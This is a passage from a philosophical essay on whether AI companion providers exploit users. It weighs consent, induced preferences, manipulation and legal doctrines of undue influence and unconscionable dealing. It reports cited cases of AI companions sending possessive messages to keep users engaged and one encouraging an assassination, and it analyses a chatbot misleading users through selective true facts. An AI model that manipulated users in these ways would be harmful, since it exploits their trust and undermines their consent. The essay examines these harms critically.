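The nonworseness claim relies mainly on benefit, while Ferguson's argument in *Exploitation’s grounding problem* relies on consent. He grants that a deal on unfair terms wrongs the weaker party unless something cancels the wrong, which gives the teacher a claim to a fair price. He then asks whether she can waive that claim, as a boxer waives the claim not to be punched.

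Ferguson first considers two theories of rights. On the will theory, holding a right means controlling it, so anyone who has a right can waive it. On the interest theory, rights protect people's interests, and some may be impossible to waive, such as workers' right to a minimum wage. Ferguson replies that an unfair but beneficial deal serves the teacher's interests better than no deal. If her interests were strong enough to give her an unwaivable right against unfair terms, they should also give her a right against being refused a deal, and hardly anyone thinks she has that right.

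This reply overlooks that being able to waive a right can weaken someone's bargaining position. If no customer could agree to more than a fair price, a provider with costs of $5 would still have good reason to sell at $12. So the teacher might be better off if she couldn't agree to pay $50, even though, once she can, paying it is better for her than going without the companion.

Ferguson also argues from everyday practice. People validly consent to buy cigarettes, lottery tickets and risky investments, which often leave them worse off. If their consent cancels complaints about harmful purchases, he argues, it should also cancel complaints about beneficial ones. People can also give things away, as Ferguson did with an old smartwatch that would have sold for about $75. He thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, then gave it to her. If an owner can validly accept either $75 or nothing,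 it is hard to see why he couldn't validly accept an unfair price in between.

An obvious objection is that someone who sells a watch cheaply to a friend doesn't want more for it, whereas an exploited person does. Ferguson answers that the other party often can't know whether the person wants more. Two sales could have identical terms and equally willing sellers, but one buyer would act wrongly because his seller wanted more, which he couldn't have known. This answer is weak in the teacher's case, because her provider set the price by estimating the most she would pay and has no reason to think she meant the extra $38 as a gift.

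Faraci had already objected to an earlier version of the waiver argument, which Benjamin Powell and Matt Zwolinski made about sweatshops. Suppose I owe you $100 but offer only $50, and you accept because you can't make me pay the rest. You haven't released me from the other $50. Faraci argues that a worker who accepts an unfair wage because she can't get a fair one hasn't released her employer either.

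Ferguson could reply that a debtor has no right to withhold the $100, while a provider may decline to sell. As in Bob's case, the disagreement is then about whether a right to decline includes a right to offer unfair terms. The debt example therefore doesn't refute Ferguson, but it shows that accepting the best available offer doesn't always mean giving up a claim.

### Fraud, pressure and coercion

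If Ferguson is right, an unfair deal wrongs the weaker party only when her consent is invalid. He considers three things that could invalidate it.

- Fraud invalidates consent when someone would have refused had they known the truth.
- Pressure does so when it distorts a person's deliberation, as a pushy car salesman's tactics might. High stakes alone don't count. A new PhD with two good job offers faces a hard choice but can still consent to either.
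- Coercion does so when one party gets agreement by threatening to do something impermissible. A rescuer who threatens to let someone drown unless she pays a fortune is coercing her, because he has a duty to save her.

In each case, he argues, the fraud, pressure or coercion also explains how the stronger party obtained the unfair terms. Unfairness alone doesn't invalidate consent. He imagines a well-paid academic who takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography. She understands the terms and doesn't need the money, so the low pay doesn't make her choice less voluntary.

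Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, gives an example that suggests otherwise. A motorist's car breaks down, and the only mechanic in town sells her a battery at the usual price. Her desperation may compromise her consent, but the sale doesn't seem exploitative. It would seem exploitative if he doubled the price because she was desperate. Barnes concludes that exploitation depends more on the terms than on flaws in consent. Ferguson can accept the first judgment, since he thinks exploitation requires both unfair terms and invalid consent. The second is harder for him to accept, because if the motorist understands the price and the mechanic is allowed to refuse to sell, Ferguson has to say that doubling the price doesn't wrong her.

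Ferguson points out an awkward result of his appeal to coercion. In Vrousalis's example, the person in the pit can't get out without help. If demanding a fortune for the rescue is coercive because rescue is a duty, then walking away without making any offer is worse. But where there is no duty to deal, threatening not to deal isn't coercive. Ferguson accepts that many deals people call exploitative, including some sweatshop contracts, would then be permissible.

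Ferguson also considers consent that is only partly valid. If someone gives up a bite of her sandwich because another person threatens to flick her ear, the threat is wrong but trivial, and her consent may still be partly valid. One option is that the deal becomes more permissible as consent becomes more valid. Ferguson prefers a threshold above which consent fully cancels the unfairness, but he doesn't say where it lies. This matters for AI companions because a user's attachment can deepen gradually. The teacher's consent might have been well above the threshold when she signed up but near it a year later, and Ferguson's theory gives no way to tell whether that happened.

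### Is the provider still free to walk away?

Both arguments depend on the provider being free to refuse the deal. The provider clearly had that freedom when the teacher first signed up. A year later, refusing would take away something she has come to rely on, partly because the provider designed it to be engaging.

It would be unreasonable to make a company run a companion forever, and few companies would launch one if they had to. More plausibly, a provider that has encouraged someone's attachment might owe her reasonable notice, time to adjust and a copy of her conversations. If so, threatening to delete the companion tomorrow unless she pays $50 would be coercive by Ferguson's definition, because deleting it so abruptly would breach that duty. If the provider gave her six months' notice and let her take her history to a rival, the same price rise would not be coercive, although it might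 still be unfair.

The product can also pressure the user directly. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) interviewed people whose AI companions had sent possessive or aggressive messages, framed as love, that pushed them to continue the relationship. Some participants said their companions had baited them into arguments. One described the experience as "triggering" and was afraid to try an AI relationship again. The interviews can't show how common such messages are or whether a company intended them. But a user who stays because of them is under the kind of pressure that could invalidate consent even on Ferguson's account.

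### Costs to other people

The nonworseness claim applies only if the deal harms no one else. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) warns that constant deference from a companion could lead users to expect deference from everyone and make them less tolerant of disagreement, though it doesn't measure this effect. It also mentions a much more serious case, in which an AI companion encouraged a man to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II.

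People may also lose the company of someone who comes to prefer a chatbot. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of posts in a Reddit community about AI companionship, one user still spent time with friends but could no longer feel attracted to people in real life. That may be a loss to potential partners, but they had no right to the user's affection. It would be different if a parent neglected a child for a chatbot.

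Ferguson doesn't deny that harms to others can make a deal wrong. He compares such deals to the sale of votes, which people might ban because it gives the rich too much power over everyone else. But he argues that the deal then wrongs those other people. If a child were neglected as a result of the deal, that would undermine the provider's appeal to the nonworseness claim, but it wouldn't show that the provider had exploited the parent.

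### Measuring gains by preferences the service created

The teacher gains $10 only if the companion is worth $60 to her. Suppose she would have paid only $15 when she signed up, and her attachment raised that amount to $60 over the following year. The extra $45 then reflects an induced preference, meaning a desire or valuation produced by the party who profits from it.

| Monthly price | Her gain by the earlier valuation ($15) | Her gain by the later valuation ($60) |
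|---|---|---|
| $12 | $3 | $48 |
| $30 | −$15 | $30 |
| $50 | −$35 | $10 |

At $50, she gains $10 by the later valuation and loses $35 by the earlier one. If the earlier valuation is correct, the deal isn't mutually beneficial, so the nonworseness claim doesn't apply to it.

The problem is worst if welfare consists only in getting what one wants. As Ferguson notes, consent then almost guarantees benefit, unless people are mistaken about their own preferences. A provider that can make someone want its product can therefore produce both the agreement and the supposed gain. On other theories of welfare, we can check the benefit separately by asking whether the teacher is less lonely, sleeps better or sees more of her friends. Ferguson's own argument doesn't require her to benefit, because he thinks people can validly consent even to deals that harm them. Making her want the product threatens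 his argument only if doing so also undermines her consent.

A defender of the provider can reply that friendship and education also change what people value. Someone who takes a music course may later pay for concerts that would once have bored her, and people would give far more to keep a friend after ten years than on the day they met. Nobody thinks the course or the friendship harmed them, and their later judgment usually seems better informed. The teacher, too, may have discovered that the evening conversations were worth more to her than she had expected.

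This is a good reply to anyone who thinks induced preferences never count, but it matters why the valuation rose. Suppose $25 of the $60 reflects how much she enjoys the conversations and $35 reflects how distressed she would be to stop. Paying $50 leaves her $10 better off than stopping now, but $25 worse off than if she had never started, because without the companion she would have had no distress to avoid. The distress would probably fade, too, so she may be paying every month to postpone something she would go through only once.

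Losing a friend is also painful, but friends don't normally charge for staying. If a friend did, and raised the price once the other person couldn't bear to lose him, most people would call it exploitation. The comparison with friendship is therefore a better defense of the attachment than of the $50 price.

Another test is whether the user endorses the change. Some clearly do, such as one person in *My Boyfriend is AI* who compared choosing an AI partner over men to choosing filet mignon over a gas-station hot dog. Such an endorsement deserves weight, though the companion may have shaped it as well as the preference. It would count for more if the user still held it after learning how the company had designed the product and what it earned from the attachment. Some users in the same community were already suspicious, and 2.3% of posts raised worries about emotional manipulation by companies.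 One of these came from a user who had noticed a push towards sexual conversation "that wasn't there before".

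## When does knowing more than the other party undermine their consent?

A patient who agrees to an operation nearly always knows less about it than the surgeon. If that alone made consent invalid, the people who most need expert help couldn't validly consent to it. So a provider's greater knowledge doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong with the agreements made by the widower or the retired teacher.

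A user's consent may be flawed if the provider lied to them, if it withheld a fact it had a duty to disclose, or if the user didn't know something that would have changed their decision. These problems often occur together, but they can also occur separately. A provider may withhold a fact it had a duty to disclose that wouldn't have changed the user's decision, and a user may not know a decisive fact because the provider didn't know it either.

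### What a patient has to understand

Medical ethics has the most detailed account of these defects. In an influential 1986 book, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treated informed consent as an autonomous choice to authorise something. On their view, a patient must understand what a treatment involves, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. This understanding can come from any source, so a cardiologist who needs heart surgery may need no explanation. In a 2007 book, Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill instead treated consent as communication between two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes their consent rules as a safeguard against deceit, coercion and similar abuses. They argued that, for this purpose, patients may need only ready access to the details in case they suspect something is wrong.

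If Faden and Beauchamp are right, the widower who clicked past the terms hasn't authorised most of what they contain. For Manson and O'Neill, it matters more whether the provider was honest with him and let him check.

Patients regularly misunderstand basic facts about their treatment, so a strict requirement of understanding would invalidate their consent to much ordinary medicine. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Dougherty therefore proposes two separate requirements, one of which concerns the duties of the party who asks for consent. If a surgeon doesn't mention that removing a man's prostate will make him sterile, and the man would have refused if he had known, the surgeon can't appeal to the signed form. The duty covers only what the surgeon could reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to warn of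 dangers that nobody had discovered, but a researcher who did so in 2000 would have had a duty to warn of them.

Dougherty's other requirement is that the person consenting has a minimum of understanding, whether or not anyone is at fault for what they don't know. He imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped under rubble. Moving the refugee at once carries a 50% risk of paralysis, while waiting for engineers carries a 10% risk of death. They share no language, so the medic can only gesture, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up to being moved. The medic has done everything possible, but the refugee still hasn't validly consented, because they know neither the main risk nor the alternatives. The medic must instead do what is best for the refugee.

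Between these two requirements, people can take responsibility for their own ignorance. Dougherty thinks that someone who ticks a box without reading terms "of reasonable length" can't complain later that they didn't know what was in them. This weakens the widower's complaint if the provider put its important terms on two clear pages, but helps him if it put a startling term on page 40, knowing that almost nobody would get that far. Some facts may also be too central for people to accept responsibility for not knowing them just by ticking a box.

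How much a doctor has to disclose depends on which legal standard applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant. Doctors can object that the third is too demanding, since they often hardly know the patient. That objection would be weaker coming from the teacher's provider, which has two years of her conversations. If it can predict what she will pay, it can probably also predict what she would want to know before paying.

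### Lies about deal-breakers

In *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013), Dougherty argues that deception invalidates consent when it conceals a deal-breaker, a feature that would have made the person unwilling to go ahead, all things considered. Lies that make no difference to the person's decision don't invalidate consent. If someone agrees to have their hair dyed chestnut and the other person secretly uses pink, they haven't consented to the pink dye. Similarly, if Aisha knows that a friend loathes Chihuahuas and gets the key to his flat by telling him that her Chihuahua is a Great Dane, she can't defend herself by pointing out that he agreed to let in a dog.

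Dougherty, whose main subject is sex, argues that lying about one's job or attitude to pets can invalidate a partner's consent if the truth would have been a deal-breaker, however trivial it seems to others, because each person decides which features of an encounter matter to them.

Many philosophers think Dougherty's view goes too far. *Consent and Deception*, a reply to Dougherty, argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent and that some deceptions are worse than others. Bromwich and Millum (2018) also reject his view in *Lies, Control, and Consent*. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, think that a deceived person often gives valid consent, but to something other than what happened. They use the conventional meaning of an agreement to distinguish serious cases, such as secretly removing a condom, from white lies.

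A narrower rule than Dougherty's seems more plausible for commercial dealings. Suppose a baker lies about how he votes, and a customer buys a loaf she wouldn't have bought had she known the truth. The lie is wrong, but she got the bread she agreed to buy. A lie more clearly invalidates consent when it concerns what someone is getting or giving up. If the provider told the widower that nobody would use his wife's messages for anything else, then trained a new product on them, it lacked his permission for that use. Dougherty would say that the lie invalidated his consent, while Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa could say that he had consented only to something else.

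### When a party may keep quiet

Silence is harder to judge than lying because it is wrong only if there was a duty to speak. Dougherty points out that he isn't deceiving his readers about the colour of his eyes by not mentioning it.

The classic American case is *Laidlaw v. Organ*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1817. Hector Organ was buying tobacco in New Orleans, where war and a British blockade had depressed prices. He had learned that the war was over. When the seller's broker asked whether he knew of anything that might affect the price, Organ didn't mention the peace. The price rose after the news came out. Chief Justice Marshall held that a buyer has no duty to share news of outside events that might affect the price. He added that each party must avoid saying anything "tending to impose upon the other", and the court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ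 had imposed on the seller.

The legal scholar Anthony Kronman defended a similar rule in 1978. He distinguished information that people work to acquire from information they come across by chance. Few companies would pay for geological surveys if they had to tell each landowner about the ore before making an offer, so a general duty to disclose would leave everyone with less useful information. Making people share what they learn by chance does society little harm, because they would learn it anyway. Kronman therefore thought it reasonable to make house sellers disclose termites, which they tend to discover just by living there.

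Kronman's argument easily covers a provider's knowledge of medicine or tax law. That knowledge undermines consent only in the usual ways, such as when the provider claims greater accuracy than its own tests show.

Organ's news of peace helps everyone who trades in tobacco set a sensible price, but the provider's estimate of what the teacher will pay mainly moves money from her to the provider. People also often can't foresee what their data will reveal. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how the retailer Target used purchases such as unscented products and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant. A father complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter advertisements for baby products, then found out that she was pregnant.

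Even so, the teacher's consent to the price may well be valid. She knows what she pays and what she gets, and people buy plane tickets knowing that the passenger in the next seat may have paid half as much. It would be different if she had asked whether $50 was the standard price and the chatbot had said yes. Her better complaint is that she never permitted the provider to use her evening conversations to set her price.

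The case for a duty to disclose is strongest for facts about the system's design and aims. Suppose the widower's provider had found in its own tests that bereaved people who used the product every night were lonelier after six months. Suppose also that he would never have signed up had he known this. The provider could not rely much on *Laidlaw*, because the court there worried about a duty to disclose where both sides had equal access to the news, and the widower had no way to discover the test results. The results also concern the product itself, so they are more like the termites than the treaty.

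The provider could answer, along Kronman's lines, that the tests were expensive and that companies will run fewer of them if they have to publish bad results. That is a real drawback. However, Dougherty's duty extends to what a provider can reasonably be expected to know, so ignorance wouldn't always excuse a company that chose not to look for serious harms.

### What counts as manipulation

In the cases so far, the user lacked a fact. A provider could also use what it knows about someone to influence how they weigh facts they already have. Most medical ethicists think that manipulation invalidates consent, but there is much less agreement about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews more than a dozen proposals, three of which are especially relevant to AI.

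Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits subliminal messages and many uses of personal data. But people also commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, and a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing.

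Robert Noggle explains manipulation in terms of mistakes. In 1996 he described it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by making the person fear something harmless or focus on something unimportant. This is a version of the view that manipulation is trickery, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the most influential approach. To cover nagging and other kinds of pressure, Noggle added in 2025 that a manipulator may instead get people to act against their own better judgement. Emotional blackmail is still a difficulty for this account. Suppose a man threatens to end a friendship unless his friend lends him her car, and she correctly judges that the friendship is worth more to her than a day without the car. She makes no mistake, but he seems to have manipulated her.

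Michael Klenk focuses on the manipulator's attitude. In his view, manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person a reason to go along. This account is too broad if it covers everyone who dresses up for a job interview. An employer can learn almost nothing from a good suit about how someone will work, and most candidates wear one only because it makes a good impression.

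Klenk's account has an advantage with AI systems because it applies even when no one plans to mislead anyone. A company might let software try thousands of messages and keep the ones that sell the most subscriptions, without anyone intending users to make a mistake or knowing why those messages work. If the company never checked whether the messages gave people a good reason to subscribe, it was careless in the way Klenk describes.

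None of the three definitions settles whether consent is valid. Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no sharp boundary and is often harmless, as when someone uses a little charm to relax a nervous guest. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether that feature is a problem. For consent, the important features are whether the influence left the user wrong about something decisive and whether the other party had a duty to prevent that.

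### An AI that says only true things

An AI system could influence someone without saying anything false. Suppose the widower asks his chatbot whether he should switch to a yearly plan. Of the ten relevant facts, five favour the plan and five count against it, but the chatbot tells him only the five in favour.

A simple calculation shows how far this could mislead him. Suppose he starts out undecided and knows that there are ten independent facts. Each fact has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the plan suits him and a one-third chance if it doesn't, so every favourable fact doubles the odds that the plan suits him and every unfavourable one halves them.

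| What he sees and believes | How confident he should be that the plan suits him |
|---|---|
| All ten facts | 50% |
| Five favourable facts, which he takes for a fair sample | 97% |
| The same five, knowing that the chatbot reports only favourable facts and stops at five | 81% |

In the second row, five doublings bring the odds to 32 to 1. His only mistake is about how the chatbot chose the facts. In the third row, he learns only that at least five of the ten facts are favourable, so he discounts them. He ends up closer to the truth but is still too confident, because he can't see the other five.

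A detailed model of the widower would give the chatbot even more power, because the same fact affects people differently. It could wait until the week of the anniversary of his wife's death to tell him, truthfully, that many bereaved people find anniversaries hardest. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, DiPaola and Calo describe how companies can use personal data to find and exploit weaknesses particular to one consumer, as well as those most people share. They imagine a companion app that offers paid erotic chat late at night, when its users are most susceptible.

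Anyone who explains something has to select what to say. A doctor can't recite a whole textbook, and a good teacher picks the example that will get through to a particular student. But even though some influence is unavoidable, not every deliberate use of it is excusable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on a crowded subway train, who can't help bumping into people but may not shove a rival for a job out of the door. The speaker's way of selecting matters, and the three accounts of manipulation differ on which ways are acceptable.

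| How the chatbot chooses true facts | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| It picks whatever will sell the plan, and he misjudges the plan | Manipulation | Manipulation, if misleading him was the aim | Manipulation |
| It picks whatever will sell the plan, but the plan suits him and he judges it correctly | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
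| It picks what matters most to his decision, without telling him how | Manipulation, if he couldn't easily notice | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |

The last row is a problem for the hidden-influence account, since it describes what people want from a good adviser. The middle row seems to favour Klenk. The plan turned out well for the widower, but the provider still treated him badly, because it would have sold him the plan whether or not it turned out well.

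The widower's consent is probably still valid in the middle row, because nothing he was wrong about would have changed his decision. In the first row, its validity depends on the role the chatbot had taken on. Shoppers expect a salesperson to leave things out, and can allow for it. But the widower asked for advice from a system he confides in every night, and it answered as if it were on his side. That gave the provider a duty either to include the main points against the plan or to make clear that it was selling. If the provider did neither, and the omitted facts would have changed his mind, it can't rely on his agreement, even though everything it told him was true.

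### Agreeing in advance to hidden influence

Perhaps the provider could avoid this problem by asking first. People sometimes sensibly agree to influence they won't notice. Someone giving up smoking might ask a chatbot to steer conversations away from cigarettes without saying so each time, because saying so would remind them of cigarettes.

Dougherty discusses a similar case, in which Taylor asks to do something surprising to Cameron, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise is a punch, Cameron can fairly say they didn't agree to it, because their consent covered only the sort of thing they implicitly had in mind. In the same way, a user who agrees that a chatbot may "personalise" their experience has probably agreed to let it remember their interests and adjust its tone, but they haven't agreed to let it time its sales offers for when they are loneliest.

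Pistilli and Trevelin are more sceptical about advance consent. They argue that people can't meaningfully consent to everything a generative system might produce from their data, because the possible outputs are endless. Their example is a voice actor who records audiobooks and whose synthetic voice could later deliver hate speech. But being unable to predict the details doesn't by itself invalidate consent. People can consent to a haircut without foreseeing every snip. The actor's problem is that hate speech isn't the kind of use they agreed to, and a contract limited to audiobooks would exclude it.

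People can therefore consent in advance to hidden influence, but a broad clause in the terms of service isn't enough. They need to know the aim of the influence and the kinds of method it may use. Dougherty thinks people can accept risks they don't fully understand if they know roughly how likely and how bad those risks are. For most commercial chatbots, only the provider could tell users this, and it would have to measure the risks first.

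It is harder to see how the user could withdraw consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that giving up a right to information is easiest to accept when one can reclaim it at any time. The ex-smoker can do this, since they chose the goal and can ask how the chatbot has been pursuing it. But a user who can't detect an influence won't know when to object, and if its purpose is to keep them subscribed, it may weaken their wish to leave. A provider relying on such consent would at least have to report regularly on what it had done, much as psychologists usually explain a deceptive experiment to participants afterwards.

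Users don't agree to apps' attempts to hold their attention just by knowing about them, because people can expect something without permitting it. Dougherty notes that a type of fraud becoming common doesn't mean that its victims consent to it.

### Is it enough to know that one is talking to an AI?

People who don't know they are talking to an AI lack an important fact. Marchegiani, in *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024), proposes two tests for whether a false belief undermines someone's autonomy. The first is whether the belief keeps their actions from doing what they intend, as when a traveller bound for Oxford boards a train to Cambridge. The second, adapted from a British medical case, is whether a reasonable person would have taken the truth into account. Mistaking a chatbot for a human can meet both tests. For example, a customer who is patient with a support agent to spare the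 agent's feelings does not achieve that aim if the agent is software.

Marchegiani cites a 2019 study of chatbots that made sales calls. The chatbots sold as much as experienced human staff when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine, but sales fell by about 80% when customers knew. Most of the sales therefore seem to have depended on customers not knowing. Those customers may still have consented, because the product was the same whoever sold it, as with the baker's loaf. Identity matters much more in companionship. Someone who pays for messages from a human friend and gets a chatbot is in the same position as the man who agreed to a Great Dane.

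The widower knows that he is talking to software, as do most users of ChatGPT or Character.AI. But that doesn't tell him what the company trained the software to do, what it found in its tests, or what it does with the things he confides. Disclosing a provider's conflicts of interest would tell users more, though they may not know how to allow for those conflicts.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that labeling a chatbot as AI also does little about harms that build up over months of conversation. In the 1960s, people who used ELIZA, a very simple program that turned their statements back into questions, quickly became emotionally involved with it, which surprised its creator. Krook also cites a study in which some people took a chatbot for a human even though it was labeled as a chatbot, and says there is growing evidence that labels can deepen trust in a system. If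 so, a notice reading only "you are talking to an AI" could make some users less cautious about what it leaves out.

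## When does trust or emotional dependence undermine consent?

Suppose the widower's provider told him everything about how it trained the chatbot, what its tests showed and how it makes money. He might still agree to almost anything the chatbot suggested, because he trusts it or can't bear to lose it. Courts have dealt with similar agreements between people, such as gifts to carers and guarantees for relatives, for more than two centuries. English and Australian judges can undo them on two main grounds: undue influence, where someone has abused another person's trust or dependence, and unconscionable dealing, where someone has knowingly taken advantage of another's special disadvantage.

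### Actual and presumed undue influence

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), usually called *Etridge (No 2)*. It combined eight appeals by or against wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' debts and later said that their husbands had unduly influenced them. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, said that courts look into "how the intention was produced", a phrase he took from an 1807 judgment.

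Sometimes a person obtains another's consent by overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Lawyers call this actual undue influence, and the person who complains has to prove it. In other cases, one person has gained influence over another through their relationship and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without applying any pressure. Typically, someone trusts another person to look after their affairs, and the trusted person puts their own interests first.

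What happens inside a close relationship is hard to prove, so courts will presume undue influence if the claimant proves two facts. First, the claimant placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained ascendancy over them. Second, the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship don't readily explain the transaction. The other party then has to produce evidence that there was no abuse. In an 1881 case, a father in financial trouble persuaded his inexperienced children to mortgage their future inheritance to pay his debts. There was no direct evidence of pressure, but he never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

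Some claimants don't have to prove that they trusted the other party. The law presumes that parents have influence over their children, solicitors over their clients, and doctors over their patients, and no evidence can rebut this. A doctor can still show that they didn't abuse that influence. The presumption doesn't apply to husbands and wives, because large gifts between spouses are not unusual.

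A claimant who can prove actual undue influence doesn't have to show that the deal was bad for them, and strictly, neither does one who relies on the presumption. But disadvantage matters mainly to the presumption, since a harmless transaction seldom calls for explanation, and the greater the disadvantage, the better the explanation has to be. Lord Nicholls took his test from *Allcard v Skinner*, an 1887 case about a woman who gave nearly all her property to a religious sisterhood. The judge there asked whether a gift was too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to explain. Lord Nicholls said that without such a limit, the law would presume that every birthday present from a child to a parent was the product of undue influence.

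Undue influence therefore doesn't fit neatly with the nonworseness claim. A provider that pressured the retired teacher into a subscription couldn't defend itself just by showing that she benefited.

### What counts as a free and informed decision

To rebut the presumption, the other party must show that the claimant made up their own mind and knew what they were doing. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) shows how demanding this test can be. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone, came to depend on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, for shopping, meals and company. In 1999, on the day a fall put him back in hospital, he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money. The money came to £297,005, almost 92% of his liquid assets. Selling the investments also exposed him to a tax bill of nearly £50,000, when he had only about £27,000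 left in cash. He died that November, and a cousin sued to recover the money for his estate.

The trial judge found that the gift was entirely Pritler's idea, that he had been thinking about it for almost a year and that Osborn had never encouraged him. The Court of Appeal left those findings in place but still set the gift aside. Nobody had told Pritler how much he was giving away, what share of his savings it was or what tax he would owe, so he hadn't given the decision "full, free and informed thought". Osborn had lied about the gift after Pritler died, but the court said it would have set the gift aside even if Osborn's conduct had been blameless. One judge, quoting a textbook, said the problem was "lack of independence" rather than lack of understanding.

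The judges relied heavily on *Allcard v Skinner*. Miss Allcard had taken vows of poverty and obedience, and the sisterhood's rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice. No one cheated or threatened her, and one judge attributed her gifts to her "enthusiastic devotion" to the sisterhood's work. The court still thought she could have recovered what remained of her property if she had asked promptly, because she made the gifts under an influence she couldn't resist while it lasted. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving.

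The surest way to rebut the presumption is to show that someone independent and qualified explained the transaction to the claimant first. But advice helps only if it frees the person from the influence. In the High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a 36-year-old woman had moved to Australia to marry a property developer worth at least $18 million. Ten days before the wedding, with her family already there and her dress made, she learned the terms of the prenuptial agreement he required. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without having children. Her own solicitor told her not to sign, and she understood that the solicitor thought it the worst such agreement the solicitor had ever seen. She signed anyway, because otherwise there would be no wedding and she had no job, visa or home of her own in Australia. The court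 set aside this agreement and a second one signed after the wedding. *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?* (Barnett, 2017) notes that five of the seven judges relied on both undue influence and unconscionable conduct, and the other two on unconscionable conduct alone.

Ms Thorne was better informed than almost any chatbot user will ever be. If she could still lack a free choice, clearer terms of service won't always give the widower one.

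### Unconscionable dealing

A person can also be at someone's mercy without trusting them. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* summarises the leading Australian case, from 1983. Mr and Mrs Amadio were Italian migrants in their seventies with little schooling and limited English. Their son asked them to guarantee his company's overdraft and told them their liability would be limited to $50,000 and six months. The guarantee had no limit, and the bank later demanded almost $240,000. The branch manager who brought them the papers knew the company was in serious trouble and had helped to disguise this by choosing which of its cheques to honour. He didn't explain the document or make sure anyone independent had.

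The High Court held that the bank couldn't enforce the guarantee. Under Justice Deane's test, the weaker party must have had a special disability that left no reasonable degree of equality between the parties, and the disability must have been evident enough to the stronger party to make it unfair to accept the weaker party's agreement. The stronger party must then show that the deal was "fair, just and reasonable". According to Justice Mason, the stronger party needn't actually know about the disadvantage if it knows facts that would alert any reasonable person to the possibility.

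| Ground | What the weaker party must prove | Must the deal be disadvantageous? | How the stronger party can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual undue influence | That improper pressure or influence produced the deal | No | By disputing that evidence |
| Presumed undue influence | Trust or dependence, and a transaction that calls for explanation | Not strictly, but a harmless one seldom calls for explanation | By showing a free and informed decision |
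| Unconscionable dealing (Australia) | A special disadvantage that was evident to the stronger party | Usually, but not in every case | By showing that the deal was fair, just and reasonable |

Grief and love can each put a person at a special disadvantage. *exploiting a persons special disability unconscionable conduct* (baron + associates, 2018) describes a case in which a widow with early dementia gave a property to her son. The court relied on her profound grief as well as her confusion. *Louth v Diprose* (Australian Contract Law) covers a 1992 case in which a man was infatuated with a woman and emotionally dependent on her. She told him she was about to be evicted and would kill herself, which was largely untrue, and he bought her a house. He was a solicitor, so he understood what it meant to put the house in her name, but the High Court still made her give it up.

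A weak bargaining position is not enough to undermine consent. In *ACCC v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* (Australian Contract Law), shopkeepers urgently needed to sell their business, largely because their daughter was ill, and couldn't sell unless their landlords renewed the lease. The landlords knew this and made them drop a legal claim in return. The High Court found no special disadvantage. By the same reasoning, a user who dislikes a price rise but has nowhere else to take his chat history is probably just in a weak bargaining position.

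Courts have also become more demanding about the stronger party's state of mind. In 2013 the High Court rejected a claim by Kakavas, a gambling addict, against a Melbourne casino where he had lost a fortune. Sheehan (2016), in *Defendant-Sided Unjust Factors*, explains that the court required proof of a predatory state of mind, so carelessness was not enough. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* (2025), argue that this test is narrower than anything in *Amadio*, and that careless failures to avoid taking unfair advantage should count too. They seem to be right about *Amadio* itself, since the manager believed that the son had already explained the guarantee to his parents. If courts insist on predation, a company could escape liability because it never looked at what its software was doing to lonely customers. The English doctrine is about as narrow, since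 it covers only morally reprehensible conduct, and claimants there rarely rely on it.

### Impaired judgement or abuse of trust?

Legal scholars disagree about why undue influence should undo a deal. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued that the weaker party's consent is impaired, and that the stronger party need not be guilty of "wicked exploitation". Others, such as Nelson Enonchong, think the claim is about wrongdoing. Courts have differed too. Osborn had to return the money whether or not she had behaved badly, and Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a similar ruling, in which the court relied on public policy rather than any dishonest act. But in a 2011 case that Sheehan discusses, the judge wrote of conscious wrongdoing.

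Impaired judgement can't be the whole explanation, because someone who gives rashly to a stranger generally can't get the gift back, even if they were thinking no more clearly than Pritler was. Rick Bigwood, one of the critics of the narrow reading of *Amadio*, attributes the difference to the relationship. In his view, a person under undue influence has partly surrendered their decisions to someone else, while the victim of an unconscionable deal has not. Miss Allcard, for example, had promised to obey, but Mr and Mrs Amadio never let the bank decide for them.

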